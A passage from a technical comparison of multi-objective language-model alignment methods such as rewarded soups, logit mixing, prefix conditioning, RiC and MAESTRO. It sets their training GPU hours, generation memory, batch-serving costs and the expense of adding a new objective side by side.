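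| Jointly trained adapters | 1 | Base model and $M$ adapters | 1 | Change $M$ multipliers |
| Prefix conditioning | 1 | 1 model | 1 | Edit the prompt |
| Ordinary instructions | 0 | 1 model | 1 | Edit the prompt |

Equal counts can require different amounts of compute, since a pass through a small reward model takes much less than one through a large base model. Value-guided decoding is hard to place in the table because, if it samples $K$ candidates for each block, the base model generates $K$ tokens for every token the user sees, and $M$ value models score each candidate.

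### GPU hours for training

Lee and colleagues measured the time taken to train Llama 2 7B on 80 GB A100 GPUs, using the harmlessness and helpfulness objectives on BeaverTails. The last column gives each total divided by 9.27 hours, the average time for one per-preference run.

| Method | GPU hours | Equivalent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Per-preference training, eleven settings | 101.94 | 11.0 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 2.2 |
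| RiC | 20.12 | 2.2 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 | 2.0 |
| Rewarded soups | 18.53 | 2.0 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 1.0 |

Among the methods that use reinforcement learning, training hours depend mostly on the number of runs. MAESTRO takes fewer hours than rewarded soups because it trains one model instead of two, and its adversary adds no visible training time.

The totals probably leave out some work. Per-preference training took 5.5 times as long as rewarded soups, exactly the ratio of eleven runs to two, so the totals don't seem to include any work that the runs share. The reinforcement learning methods start from a model that has already had 20,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, and RiC's main stage also consists of 20,000 such steps. If Lee and colleagues counted supervised fine-tuning only for RiC, the comparison overstates RiC's training time relative to the other methods.

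Tuning also adds training time. With two experts, the short trial runs that choose the skew setting for Bone Soups would add about 11 hours if a full run takes 9.27 hours. A prefix method with a fixed distribution of training weights may also need several attempts, and trying three distributions would take about 27 hours. MAESTRO avoids the search over distributions, but its developers still have to choose a learning rate and a KL penalty.

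#### Why RiC's share of the cost differs

*Rewards-in-Context* reports that RiC needed 153.2 GPU hours, about 10% of the 1,477.1 needed for per-preference training. Lee and colleagues measured this share at about 20%.

The number of per-preference runs can't explain the difference, because it works in the opposite direction. *Rewards-in-Context* used five runs for comparison and Lee and colleagues used eleven. With eleven runs at the same cost each, RiC's share in its own study would have been about 5%. With five runs, its share in the later study would have been about 43%. The hours for a single run show what changed:

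| | *Rewards-in-Context* | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One per-preference run | 295.4 hours | 9.3 hours |
| RiC | 153.2 hours | 20.1 hours |
| RiC relative to one run | 0.52 | 2.17 |

Reinforcement learning took about 32 times fewer hours per run in the later study, while RiC took only 7.6 times fewer. Dataset size probably explains part of this difference. BeaverTails has about 30,000 training examples, compared with about 160,000 in the dataset used in *Rewards-in-Context*. A reinforcement learning run that goes through the data once gets shorter with a smaller dataset, but Lee and colleagues kept RiC's 20,000 fine-tuning steps and its rounds of 20,000 new responses. The smaller dataset would account for a factor of about five in the reduction for reinforcement learning. Different hardware, software or response lengths may account for the rest.

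RiC's training hours also depend heavily on its online stage. Training took 54.0 hours without that stage, 103.6 hours with one round of new responses and 153.2 hours with two. Without the online stage, RiC would have needed less than 4% of the hours of per-preference training, but its front would have been worse.

### Completions and adapter sizes

Karouzos and Aletras compare costs by counting *completions*, the responses a model generates during training. These are the counts for Qwen3.5-9B with two objectives. The sizes in megabytes assume 16 bits per parameter.

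| Method | Runs | Completions | Adapter parameters | Size | Preferences offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | 26 MB | Any |
| Prefix conditioning | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | 13 MB | Any |
| Merging two experts | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | 26 MB | Any |
| Routing | 3 | 96,000 | 19.9 million | 40 MB | Any |
| Five fixed specialists | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 66 MB | Five |

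Even five adapters add less than 0.4% to the base model's 18 GB or so, so the differences in storage hardly matter. The number of completions matters more, because generating responses takes much of the time in this kind of training.

Karouzos and Aletras point out, however, that the number of completions does not measure elapsed time. One completion can have 50 tokens and another 1,000. The work after generation also varies. MAESTRO's 8.95-hour run generated roughly 34,000 responses, about as many as one LambdaMix run, but its training algorithm went over each batch four times, while LambdaMix used each response for a single update.

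Scoring also narrows LambdaMix's advantage over merging. LambdaMix requires 64,000 scores, two for each of its 32,000 completions. Training two experts to merge requires the same number, because each expert has its own 32,000 completions scored on one objective. This makes little difference when the reward models are small, like the GPT-2 models that Lee and colleagues used, but it matters more when they are nearly as large as the model in training.

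Some methods, such as preference vectors, need no completions. In the same study, preference vectors were trained on stored pairs of responses, but they still required four training runs.

### Speed and memory during generation

Wang and colleagues timed generation on 1,000 prompts and found that DeRa, which runs two models for every token, took about twice as long as their method, CLP, which runs one. Logit mixing with $M$ experts of equal size takes $M$ times the computation of one averaged model. Running the experts on separate GPUs can shorten generation time, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

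In a heavily used product, the extra GPU time that logit mixing needs for generation quickly exceeds the time spent on training. Rewarded soups and logit mixing can use the same two experts, which took 18.53 GPU hours to train in the BeaverTails test. Logit mixing takes about twice as many GPU hours as a soup to generate the same text, so its extra generation time would roughly equal the training time once the soup had served users for 18.53 GPU hours.

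CLP's cost is memory. Mixing only the attention layers cuts the extra memory to about 20% of the full version's, but this is not the same as adding 20% to the size of the model, because the extra memory grows with the number of objectives. If $S$ is the number of parameters with separate copies and $P$ is the size of the whole model, the total is

$$M S+(P-S)$$

For a 220-million-parameter model with three objectives, the full version stores 660 million parameters. If the attention layers hold 20% of the parameters, the attention version stores 308 million, 40% more than a single model.

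PARM runs one reward model where GenARM runs $M$, and this saves a smaller share of the parameters when the base model is larger. With two objectives and 7B models throughout, GenARM uses 21 billion parameters for each token and PARM uses 14 billion, a third fewer. When the same reward models guide a 65B model, the totals are 79 and 72 billion, only 9% fewer for PARM. The difference in measured speed may be larger or smaller than the difference in parameter counts.

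### A serving example

Suppose a provider offers a 7B model with three objectives to many users who weight them differently. At 16 bits per parameter, one model takes 14 GB and three full experts take 42 GB. A rank-8 adapter for four 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in each of 32 layers holds about 8.4 million numbers, or 17 MB, so the base model and three adapters take about 14.05 GB.

The text in progress also takes up memory, because the software keeps a *cache* of intermediate results for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. For a model like Llama 2 7B, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, or 0.52 GB for a conversation of 1,000 tokens. Logit mixing needs one cache per expert. The next table estimates how many such conversations fit on an 80 GB GPU if nothing else uses its memory.

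| Arrangement | Weights | Cache per conversation | Conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with a 100-token prefix | 14 GB | 0.58 GB | 114 |
| Base model with three adapters, mixed for each user | 14.05 GB | 0.52 GB | 125 |
| Logit mixing with three adapters | 14.05 GB | 1.57 GB | 41 |
| Logit mixing with three full experts | 42 GB | 1.57 GB | 24 |
| A separate averaged model for each user | 14 GB per user | 0.52 GB | 5 |

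Adapters thus solve only half of logit mixing's memory problem. They make the experts small, but each conversation still needs three caches.

#### Sharing a batch

To generate a token, a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory. If several users share the same weights, the GPU can read them once and generate a token for every user in the *batch*. At 2 terabytes per second, roughly the speed of an 80 GB A100, reading 14 GB of weights takes 7 milliseconds. Reading the caches of 50 conversations takes another 13 milliseconds, so 50 users in one batch could each receive a token about every 20 milliseconds. If each user had a different averaged model, the GPU would have to read 700 GB of weights for the same 50 tokens, which would take 350 milliseconds even if all the weights fitted in memory.

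Users with different preferences can easily share a batch with prefix conditioning and ordinary instructions, because the preference is only text. They can also share one with logit mixing, because every conversation goes through the same experts and the software applies the preference weights only when it combines the experts' scores.

Adapters allow sharing too, because a layer's output for an input $x$ splits into parts:

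$$W(w)\,x=W_0x+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_i w_i\,B_i(A_ix)$$

If the serving software supports different proportions within one batch, it can compute $W_0x$ for the whole batch and then add the adapters' outputs in each user's proportions. With three rank-8 adapters, this adds about 1.2% to the multiplications in an adapted layer. Karouzos and Aletras note that a provider can instead merge the adapters into the base weights before generation when the preference is fixed. Merging removes the extra multiplications, but only users with the same preference can share the merged model.

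The same method works for soups of full experts. The software multiplies each input by all three experts' matrices and averages the results within every layer. This gives the same output as the averaged model and needs only one cache per conversation. However, the GPU has to read 42 GB of weights and do three times as many multiplications, so the soup loses most of its speed advantage over logit mixing.

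#### When averaging for each user becomes a bottleneck

Averaging three full experts requires reading 42 GB and writing 14 GB, which takes about 28 milliseconds if everything is already in GPU memory. Generating a 500-token answer for a single user takes about 3.6 seconds, so the averaging adds less than 1% to the time. For a ten-token answer, it adds almost 40%. If the experts are outside GPU memory and the connection carries 25 GB per second, moving them takes 1.7 seconds, which is enough time to generate more than 200 tokens.

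Losing the shared batch usually slows serving much more than averaging the weights does. If 50 users with different weights each want 500 tokens, serving them one after another takes about three minutes, compared with about ten seconds in a shared batch. Averaging becomes the bottleneck mainly when answers are short and nearly every request has new weights, or when the experts don't fit on the GPU.

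A provider could round the weights on the objectives to steps of 0.1 so that more users share a model. Three objectives would still allow 66 models, which together take up 924 GB. Rounding therefore helps most when nearly all users choose the same few settings.

#### What a longer prefix costs

MAESTRO's complete prefix, with instructions and descriptions of three objectives, has about 70 words, or roughly 100 tokens. The GPU can process these tokens together in a few milliseconds before it generates the answer. They also occupy about 50 MB of cache per conversation and leave slightly less room for the user's text. This overhead is small for most requests but relatively large for a short question with a one-word answer.

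If the user changes the weights during a conversation, the model must reprocess every token after them, because the cached results for those tokens depend on the weights. MAESTRO puts the weights at the very beginning, so changing them after 4,000 tokens of conversation means processing all 4,000 again, which takes at least 0.2 seconds on an A100. RiC puts its target scores after the question, so the cached results for the question remain valid.

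Adapters have the same problem as MAESTRO when the weights change, because the cached results came from the old mixture. With logit mixing, each expert's cache depends only on the text, so new weights can take effect at the next token without any recomputation. Logit mixing would therefore work especially well for a slider that users move constantly, although it needs more computation per token.

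### Adding an objective

The hours below are for a developer who already offers two objectives and wants to add a third. They are based on the 9.27 hours per run that Lee and colleagues measured and assume that adding the third objective doesn't lengthen a run.

| Family | New training | Lasting cost in generation |
|---|---|---|
| Per-preference training | 55 new settings, about 510 hours | None |
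| Rewarded soups | One expert, about 9 hours | None after averaging |
| Bone Soups | All three experts, about 28 hours | None after averaging |
| Logit mixing | One expert, about 9 hours | One more pass per token |
| GenARM | One reward model | One more reward-model pass per token |
| PARM | The single reward model again | None |
| Jointly trained adapters | All the adapters together | A few more multiplications per layer |
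| Prefix with relative weights | The model again, about 9 hours | A slightly longer prompt |
| Prefix with target scores | New scores for the data, then the model again, about 20 hours | A few more tokens |
| Ordinary instructions | None | One more sentence in the prompt |

Adding a third objective requires 55 new runs with per-preference training if the weights vary in steps of 0.1. There are 66 weight settings in total, but models already exist for the 11 that give the new objective no weight. Bone Soups requires retraining the existing experts because each expert's training reward includes every objective.

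All the trained methods also need data on the new objective or a program that can score outputs against it. If no suitable reward model exists, collecting human comparisons may cost more than the training runs in the table. Ordinary instructions avoid this expense. So does naming the new objective in the prefix of an already trained model, which worked to some extent for MAESTRO.

A single prefix model needs fewer training runs than the methods with separate experts, even if a developer keeps adding objectives and retrains the model after each addition. Going from two objectives to five, one at a time, takes four runs in total for the prefix model, five for rewarded soups (two at the start and one for each addition) and 14 for Bone Soups. This comparison assumes that the length of a run stays constant.

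That assumption gets less safe as $M$ grows, because one model has to learn a larger range of preferences. Lee and colleagues trained MAESTRO with up to three objectives and tripled the adversary's step size for the third. The LambdaMix experiments used at most two. Retraining a shared model also changes its answers for the old objectives, so the developer has to test those again. Adding an expert to a soup or to logit mixing doesn't change the old models, so users who give the new objective no weight get the same model as before.
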